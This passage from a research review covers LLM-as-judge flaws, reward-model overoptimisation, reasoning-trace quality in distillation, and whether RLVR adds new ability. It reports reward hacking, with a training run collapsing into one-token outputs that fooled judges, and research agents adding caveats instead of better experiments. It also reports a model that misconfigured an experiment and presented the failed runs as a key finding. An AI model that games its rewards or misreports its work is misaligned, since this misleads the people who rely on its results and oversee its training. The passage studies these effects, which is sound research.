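A judge is a fixed program with flaws, like any other verifier, but its flaws are harder to find by reading the code. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that several judges, asked to compare an answer with a reference, often accepted an answer that consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers found the problem when a training run collapsed and the model produced little except such openings. Adding these empty answers, marked as wrong, to the judge's training data largely fixed the problem, but this would not help with flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

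Less obvious flaws also add up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against one of the small ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in true quality followed

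d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Selecting from a larger number makes the result worse. An evolutionary search selects from thousands of programs, generation after generation, so it would probably pass such a peak early on.

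In Novikov and colleagues' AlphaEvolve, a language model's ratings of qualities such as simplicity only supplement the computed scores. Google's AI Co-Scientist, by contrast, uses ordinary language for both its hypotheses and the criteria for judging them. Novikov and colleagues argue that using computed scores largely avoids the problem of model hallucinations, which lets the search continue for many steps. They think the two approaches could be combined.

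Judges may also favour work like their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports tests by the research group Epoch AI in which models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model with this bias supplies the reward for its own training, the training will reinforce its existing habits.

Kirgis and colleagues saw a milder problem in agents that wrote research papers and asked AI reviewers for feedback. Over dozens of revisions, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. A rubric with a criterion such as "acknowledges its limitations" would have rewarded those caveats. The accuracy of the reviews is still a hopeful sign for AI judges, because such criticism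 could provide a useful reward if agents had to fix the faults to earn it.

### How much does this limit progress?

Kapoor and two colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of their evidence comes from the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, to which all three contributed. An agent received the central question of an unpublished AI paper and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

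The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the original authors had chosen. But they then rejected these ideas based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures.

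Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The marks are so low that bias seems unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment measured the gap at only one point in time, with models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it supports the claim that a gap exists but not that it is growing.

Epoch AI's tests come closer to measuring change. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria they met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit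 on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement.

In the November round, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This is some of the best evidence for a gap between benchmark results and usefulness. The evidence on growth is mixed. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not improve.

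There is also evidence that AI models are getting better at open-ended work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. That task was long and messy, but it had a clear endpoint, unlike the research papers.

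In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. Mercor built the tasks itself, and Epoch's results suggest how far such a score may be from usable work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he finds areas where it falls well behind people. He bases this judgement on his own use of the model, which can show what it does at its best but not how often it fails.

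Much of the disagreement is about how far open-ended work can be broken into verifiable parts. AI research has many such parts. Agents have already beaten experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones, though people first had to define a numerical score for each problem. If verifiable parts took 80% of a project's time and AI cut that time to zero, the project would go five times as fast. At 50%, it would go only twice as fast.

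Measuring whether the gap is growing will be difficult. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used became public after their experiment, so a newer model could look up its findings. Each later test needs a new unpublished paper, and nobody can be sure that its question is as hard as the previous paper's.

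## Which properties of verified data make it good for training

Even a verifier that never errs guarantees only that the final answer is right. People who call reasoning traces "high quality" may mean that the final answers are right, that the reasoning is sound, that the traces suit the model being trained, or that the traces are varied. A dataset can have any of these properties without the others.

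Suppose two models must find the perimeter of a square with sides of length 4. The first calculates the area instead, and its answer, 4 × 4 = 16, happens to be correct. The same method gives 25 for a square with sides of length 5, whose perimeter is 20. The second model correctly adds the four sides but miscopies one and gets 4 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 17. Rejection sampling keeps the first trace and discards the second, although only the second uses the right method.

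### How much the final answer matters

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest open set of comparisons, with more than 1,000 experiments on how to build fine-tuning data for reasoning. Most of them trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. To test answer filters, the researchers generated 63,200 answers and drew 31,600 from those that passed each filter. For mathematics questions, training on all 63,200 answers gave an average score of 41.9%, a random half gave 41.6%, and answers approved by a GPT model gave 40.0%. Some filters did better on code and science questions, but none clearly beat training on all the answers, so the researchers did not filter answers in the final dataset of 1.2 million examples.

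A GPT judge makes mistakes that could have hidden the benefit of training on correct traces, but comparisons using known answers also find only a modest benefit. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), training on 4,618 correct traces raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. The same number of traces with wrong answers raised it to 63.1%, two thirds of the gain. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with newer models, using 16 answers to each of 3,000 mathematics questions and splitting the 48,000 traces by whether the final answer was correct. Training only on the wrong ones kept 94.7% of the gain.

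These experiments don't isolate correctness, because wrong answers come mostly from harder questions, and harder questions may be better to train on. Guha and colleagues found that choosing questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's answers, improved results by 4% to 6% over choosing at random. *Hint Tuning* (2026) describes a correctness filter that kept 421 of 1,000 traces and mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. Training on the full set produced a better model, but that set was also more than twice as large. Filtering by correctness may therefore remove both errors and useful questions, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Pairing a right and a wrong trace for every question would be a cleaner test.

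A long trace with a wrong answer can also consist mostly of valid steps. This is less likely in a short solution. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) introduced a realistic error into one step of solutions to grade-school problems and usually carried it through to the end. A 1-billion-parameter model trained only on faulty solutions solved 13.8% of test problems within two attempts, compared with 43.6% after training on the originals.

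Reinforcement learning then brought all these models back to about 60%. Models fine-tuned on only eight three-line sums, all wrong, reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that the models learned the layout of an answer from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. However, models fine-tuned on eight correct sums reached only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach more than correct ones, so the eight-point gap may be due to chance, and the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

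### Whether the reasoning has to make sense

Li, Cao and colleagues also damaged their correct traces in various ways before training on them:

| Training traces | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| no training | 56.7% |
| undamaged | 66.3% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
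| all steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5% |
| extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

They conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The table only partly supports this, because replacing every digit ruined the model's performance. Shuffling also damages content, since a calculation may come before the numbers it uses.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on examples that each contained a maze, a record of a standard algorithm searching it, and the path to the goal. A model trained with the correct records solved 79.9% of new mazes. When the records were swapped between mazes, so that they had nothing to do with the problem, the model solved 83.3%. Without records, it solved 10.0%. On a type of maze with loops, the model trained with swapped records solved 89.1%,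 compared with 56.2% for the one trained with correct records. Mixing correct and swapped records could do worse than using either kind alone, which led the researchers to suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

Two members of that team took part in a 2026 study that found a clear limit. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

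| Operations needed | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| exactly 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were useless on long problems, where they did no better than leaving the trace out. It isn't clear why the results are so different for mazes. The path through a maze may already give the solution move by move, while a long calculation needs a place to store intermediate results.

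Sound training traces don't guarantee sound output either. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces came with an invalid trace. About half of these invalid traces had a step that used the wrong quantity, which can go unnoticed if that quantity has the same value as the right one. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine. On 784 questions that a model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter on final answers misses these wrong steps, which could mislead a doctor who relied on the explanation.

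### Reasoning written towards a known answer

When a model fails to solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the cost. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 mathematics problems under different instructions, the researchers kept only traces with the right answer, and the same model then trained on them. The table gives its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

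| How the model wrote its training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| answer hidden | 95.1% |
| answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |
| answer shown, for a final check | 93.7% |

On AIME problems the loss was 27 points. The model scored 95.2% before this training, so even the best traces produced no measurable improvement, and the experiment shows only how much harm the others did. Traces written towards a known answer stated it within the first fifth of the text 47% of the time, compared with 27% when the answer was hidden. The model trained on known-answer traces learned to do the same, and it ran out of space before giving an answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the model trained on hidden-answer traces.

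All the harmful traces had passed the correctness check. The result also somewhat supports the earlier concern about explanations a model invents for an edit after the search has found it.

### A stronger teacher is not always a better one

In distillation, the teacher is the model that writes the traces and the student is the model that trains on them. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics questions, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on average. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on QwQ-32B's traces, scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

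*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 teachers with five students on the same 5,000 problems. These are some of the average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
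| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |

Four of the five students did at least as well with a 4-billion-parameter teacher as with a 671-billion-parameter one. A match between teacher and student model families can't fully explain this, because the small teacher, a Qwen model, also did as well as any other teacher for the Llama student.

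Yang, Lai and colleagues propose a measure of fit that needs no trial training. For each token of a trace, they find its rank among the tokens the student might have written next, and its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the student gave it. The rank-surprisal ratio is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and a lower ratio should mean a better trace. Three invented traces, each made up of one kind of token, show how it works:

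| Tokens in the trace | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what the student would write anyway | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 19.5 |
| unexpected but plausible | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 | 1.3 |
| foreign to the student | 0.001 | 100 | 6.91 | 14.5 |

The ratio favours traces that the student would probably not have written but can still follow. Across the teachers, its ranking closely matched the students' results, with an average rank correlation of magnitude 0.86.

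However, rankings of teachers may not carry over between experiments. GPT-OSS-120B was a worse teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for all five students above. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that it was a better teacher than a later version of DeepSeek-R1, using verified traces for identical problems. They attribute the difference to how often DeepSeek-R1's traces branch off into alternatives, and the student improved when they removed the traces that branched most often.

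How closely training data resembles a model's own output can matter more than whether the data is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers sometimes trained a model better than correct solutions written by people. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like the model also helped.

### Variety, duplicates and repetition

Variety could mean more questions, more answers to each question, or fewer repeats. Developers often have to trade one for another.

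Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions. The best source gave an average score of 38.8% and the worst gave 21.6%. A mixture of the top two reached 41.3%, but a mixture of 16 scored only 36.4%. Every added source was weaker than the top two, so the drop doesn't show that variety is harmful. For a fixed number of examples, drawing 16 answers per question worked about as well as using more questions, and removing duplicate questions had no consistent effect.

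Yu and colleagues likewise found that 500 questions with 128 attempts each were about as good as 16,000 questions with four. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, came to a different conclusion for larger budgets. In physics, more questions beat more answers per question at every budget they tried. In mathematics the two were level at first, and then questions pulled ahead. With a fixed set of questions, they describe the student's accuracy as

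P(r) ≈ P∞ − A · r^(−α)

where r is the number of answers per question, P∞ is a ceiling that depends on the questions and the teacher, and A and α come from fitting the curve. If α were 0.5, halving the distance to the ceiling would take four times as many answers. New questions can raise the ceiling itself. Questions that a model had derived from the existing ones did not help, though. At equal size, they did worse than further answers to the originals.

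The two studies may have reached different results because they tested different kinds of questions. Contest mathematics, which makes up much of Yu's evaluation, rewards careful use of a few known techniques. Guo's university-level questions probably require more facts, which extra answers to old questions can't supply.

Training repeatedly on a small set of examples can also work better than training once on a larger set. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 51,200 updates, with one example per update. The model averaged 39% when it made 32 passes through 1,600 traces, and 17% when it made one pass through 51,200 traces. The model trained with repetition finished 89% of its answers, compared with 24% for the single-pass model, so a good part of the gain may come from learning to end its answers.

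### When failed attempts help

Wrong traces are most useful when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues started with 512 correct traces and added five times as many wrong ones, which raised a small model's average from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that including wrong traces also improved results outside the training domain.

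A developer can turn a failed attempt into an example of error correction. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) illustrates this with the perimeter of a 3-by-2 rectangle. The model first answers 3 × 2 = 6. In the continuation, that product is identified as the area, and adding all four sides gives 10. Training on the whole text could teach a model to notice such errors, but it also makes the original error more likely unless the developer excludes that part from the loss. Another weakness is that the model that wrote the continuation had access to the right answer. Guo and colleagues tested traces that go from error to check to repair and found no consistent advantage over plain rejection sampling.

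*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes creating training examples from problems the teacher never solves on its own, by adding hints where a failed attempt stops making progress. Heavier hinting was associated with more repetition in the student's own answers. *ReflectRL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model reflects on failed attempts instead of imitating them. Expert models' failed attempts were more useful for this than the model's own.

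Failed attempts seem most likely to teach errors when they are short and consist mostly of the mistake, with no correction afterwards. SOAR avoids this by pairing each failed program with a puzzle it does solve.

### Many answers from a weak model or few from a strong one

The compute needed to generate a token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a 9-billion-parameter model can write about three answers with the compute a 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. Suppose the large model solves a problem 40% of the time and the small one 20%. Three tries give the small model a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of at least one correct solution, so it solves more problems with the same compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) found that, with equal sampling compute, the weaker model solved more problems and produced more varied solutions, and models trained on its data consistently did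 better.

Later studies mostly fix the number of examples instead of the computation, but they suggest where the result might stop holding. Kopiczko and colleagues used teachers with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. If their traces are equally long, generating 800 with the large teacher takes about as much computation as generating 10,700 with the small one. The student reached 30.1% when trained on those 800 traces, but never exceeded 21.6% when trained on the small teacher's traces, even with as many as 25,600. Guo and colleagues also found that a stronger teacher raised the limit on student performance. The success of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen teacher shows that a small model can be good enough, but a weak teacher that rarely solves the hard problems can't compensate by producing more traces.

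### What this suggests for search traces

None of these experiments trained on the records of an evolutionary search, so applying their results to systems such as AlphaEvolve requires inference. The most important difference is length, because a wrong trace of several thousand words may contain only one mistake, while a failed three-line edit may consist entirely of the mistake. Failed edits therefore probably resemble Misra's corrupted solutions more than Yu's wrong traces. This would fit the earlier result from *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, in which adding edits that lowered the score made a model worse on one problem. A sensible rule would be to keep edits whose gains survive a second evaluation, and failed edits only together with the repairs that followed.

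Near-copies can still be harmful even though repetition helps, because they favour one lineage over the others, whereas Kopiczko's experiments repeated every example equally often. A developer could keep a few clearly different edits per lineage and train on the whole set several times. Guo's results also support the earlier suggestion to add problems instead of extending the runs.

The model's reasoning seems worth keeping, especially for edits that take many steps to work out. If it wasn't recorded, showing a model the finished edit and asking it to justify the edit is risky. A safer method is to give the model only the parent program, let it reason afresh, and keep the attempts that the verifier scores well. Most attempts may fail, though, which adds to the compute required. Training on the code alone, as SOAR does, avoids this extra compute.

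*Learning from Contrasts* (2026) offers a compromise in which a strong model compares good and bad search paths and writes new examples from them. Its dataset has 30,000 examples, compared with about 590,000 for methods that select samples, and reduces fine-tuning from 192 GPU-hours to 10. But the strong model has access to which paths succeeded, so a developer should check whether its examples reveal the answer too early.

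Traces also fit a model better when they come from a closely related model. Gemini's search records would probably suit the next Gemini better than they would suit another company's model, and researchers could test that with the rank-surprisal ratio before training.

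## Whether training on verified answers adds new ability

A model may score higher after training because it has learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or because it now solves on the first try problems that used to take it many tries. Researchers call the second effect sharpening, and they disagree about whether RLVR does much else. The dispute matters for learning from search, which is meant to give the next model abilities that the current one lacks.

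### Measuring what a model can reach

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.01 and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 0.92. If training raises the success rate to one in two, pass@1 rises from 0.01 to 0.5, while pass@256 rises only from 0.92 to almost 1. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all.

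Nobody knows the true success rate, so researchers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Treating the observed rate of 2 in 10 as the true rate would give 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, and this shortcut is too low on average.

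### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one or a few tries per question, but the base models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

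In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 contest problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
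| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Coverage fell even on the training problems. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every k.

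They suggest the cause is the enormous number of possible texts. A program learning Go can start from random moves, but a language model has to explore by sampling from what it learned in pretraining, and RLVR can't reward an answer the model never samples.

Some of their claims are too strong. They write that base models overtake the trained models on all benchmarks, but all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared gave a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model. They also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's answers, but the probabilities they measured to support this come from only two AIME problems.

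### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough tries, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and had a smaller language model judge each trace several times. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure up to k = 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier tests and absent on Minerva.

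They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 20% of traces are sound, and 90% of sound traces and 10% of unsound ones reach the right answer. In a large group, the average advantage is then +1.46 for a sound trace and −0.36 for an unsound one. But this is compatible with sharpening, because the base model already sometimes writes sound traces.

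Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and checked some traces by hand. On the hardest AIME problems that each model solved, they found at least one sound trace for 5 of 6 problems with the base model and 4 of 6 with the trained one. The sample is tiny and comes from a smaller model, but human checking avoids one possible bias: a judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1, like the one Wen and colleagues used, may rate reasoning that resembles its own more highly. Luck also can't easily explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass every test.

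### Longer training

Researchers at NVIDIA thought that earlier experiments might have stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. Their method, ProRL, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. It also regularly resets the reference model in the KL term, so that the term doesn't keep pulling the model back to its starting point. They reported that the trained model solved puzzles that the starting model could not.

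Four of ProRL's developers later helped test this claim more thoroughly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave the second ProRL model and its starting model 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 tries at each. Both models solved 2,388 of them at least once. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175.

Chance alone would produce some gains and losses. If both models solve a question once in n tries on average, n samples from either model have a 63% chance of including a success, so the question would appear as a gain 23% of the time and as a loss 23% of the time. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses. Some of the losses may be questions the starting model solved only by lucky guesses. The first ProRL model's final answers varied much less than the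 starting model's, so it would make fewer such guesses. This matters most on AIME, where 8,192 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right number.

ProRL mainly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, it raised first-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the models with and without ProRL training both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On three other types of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of tries shown, so the training appears to have added some coverage.

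Coverage can also rise during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model's pass@256 on grade-school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still argue that training sharpens existing ability, because the model's internal signals of a reasoning error became no clearer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training and present by the end, which suggests the opposite. Neither finding about a model's internals shows whether training lets it solve new problems.

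### Problems the base model never solves

The best evidence for new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They wrote programming puzzles in a language they invented, based on an old game about sorting robots by their coloured tape, so that no model could have seen the solutions. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 tries at each. After training, it solved nearly all of them.

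Ordinary GRPO failed because every answer scored zero. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, and fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but the model now had a few complete successes. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution even with partial credit. Practice on an easier family that involved similar pattern matching helped, but practice on another family of about the same difficulty didn't.

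In another test, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none that required a new kind of insight. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much weaker results for combining skills in mathematics. But *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found transfer in a number game, where trained models built expressions with structures they hadn't practised.

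Zero successes in 12,800 tries suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 4,000, but doesn't prove that success was impossible. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so one can always describe reinforcement learning as raising an existing probability. The practical question is whether the model will produce the right answer often enough during training to learn from it.

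In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a small artificial world to measure how often a behavior must succeed during training for a model to learn it. Their models had learned that a key usually opens a chest, and had to learn to try another tool after the key had failed several times. Whether they learned this depended on the expected number of GRPO groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and won. A training run had an even chance of learning to switch with about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance with about 80. When the models' pretraining data showed the switch in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions, no run learned it with the standard budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four or eight times that budget. The figure of 35 may not apply to large models, but the experiment shows how the effect of a limited budget can be mistaken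 for a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

### Rewards that contain no information

If RLVR teaches reasoning, it should matter whether the rewards are correct. Yet Shao and colleagues, whose random rewards helped Qwen models but did little for Llama and OLMo, also saw gains from other faulty rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
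|---|---|
| for correct answers | 29.1 |
| for matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| at random | 21.4 |
| for putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the cap on each GRPO update. With a typical cap of 20%, training can raise a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 before the cap applies. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the cap never stops an upward push on a very likely token, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. One of this model's tendencies was to reason by writing code, which was correlated with correct answers.

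*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test problems in the model's pretraining data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated calculations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of the cap is too small to explain the result, and points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

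Formatting probably accounts for a good part of the gain. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the model before training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured 64.5% for the same model when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the text. This 15-point gap involved no training, though the sampling settings may also have differed.

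Memorised problems also weaken the case that RLVR adds no new ability. If a base model has seen the test problems, its high pass@256 may partly reflect recall, which makes RLVR look as if it had nothing left to add. Results from Qwen models on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence for either side.

### How training narrows the range of answers

Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 30% of its attempts and by another in 3%. A group of 16 attempts contains about five successes with the first method and usually none with the second. Every correct answer in the group gets the same advantage, so the common method receives about ten times as much reinforcement. It becomes more common, and the rare method may disappear. The model may then lose the ability to solve other problems where only the rare method works.

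Chen and colleagues found that most of this narrowing comes from continued training on problems the model can already solve. During 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, the share on which the model got at least seven of eight answers right rose from 16% to 64%. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 tries, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that learning hard problems can give a model new abilities but make it forget easier problems. This would explain how one side of the dispute can find new solutions while the other finds lower coverage.

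One remedy is to train for pass@k directly. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. For k = 8, this factor is 7.5 when p is 1% and only 0.06 when p is 50%, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. TTT-Discover's objective, which favours exceptional scores, has a similar purpose.

Chen and colleagues base their own method on this factor. They estimate it from eight answers per problem, with k set to 16. A problem with no correct answers gets a weight of 6, one with a single correct answer gets 2.1, and those with four or more get none. They also give wrong answers a negative reward without subtracting the group average, so a group with no correct answers still pushes the model away from its mistakes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

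| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| weighted by expected gain | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. On two other tests, pass@256 stayed within 0.2 points of the base model's. The method is better at preventing losses than at adding coverage, and it slightly lowers first-try accuracy. Stopping after five passes also preserved much of the coverage, with less effort.

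Other methods reward variety, often by encouraging the model to be less certain about each token. Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can fail to make the answers more varied. ProRL made the model less certain about individual tokens, yet its final answers became less varied, so the wording may have changed more than the ideas.

### What evolutionary search changes

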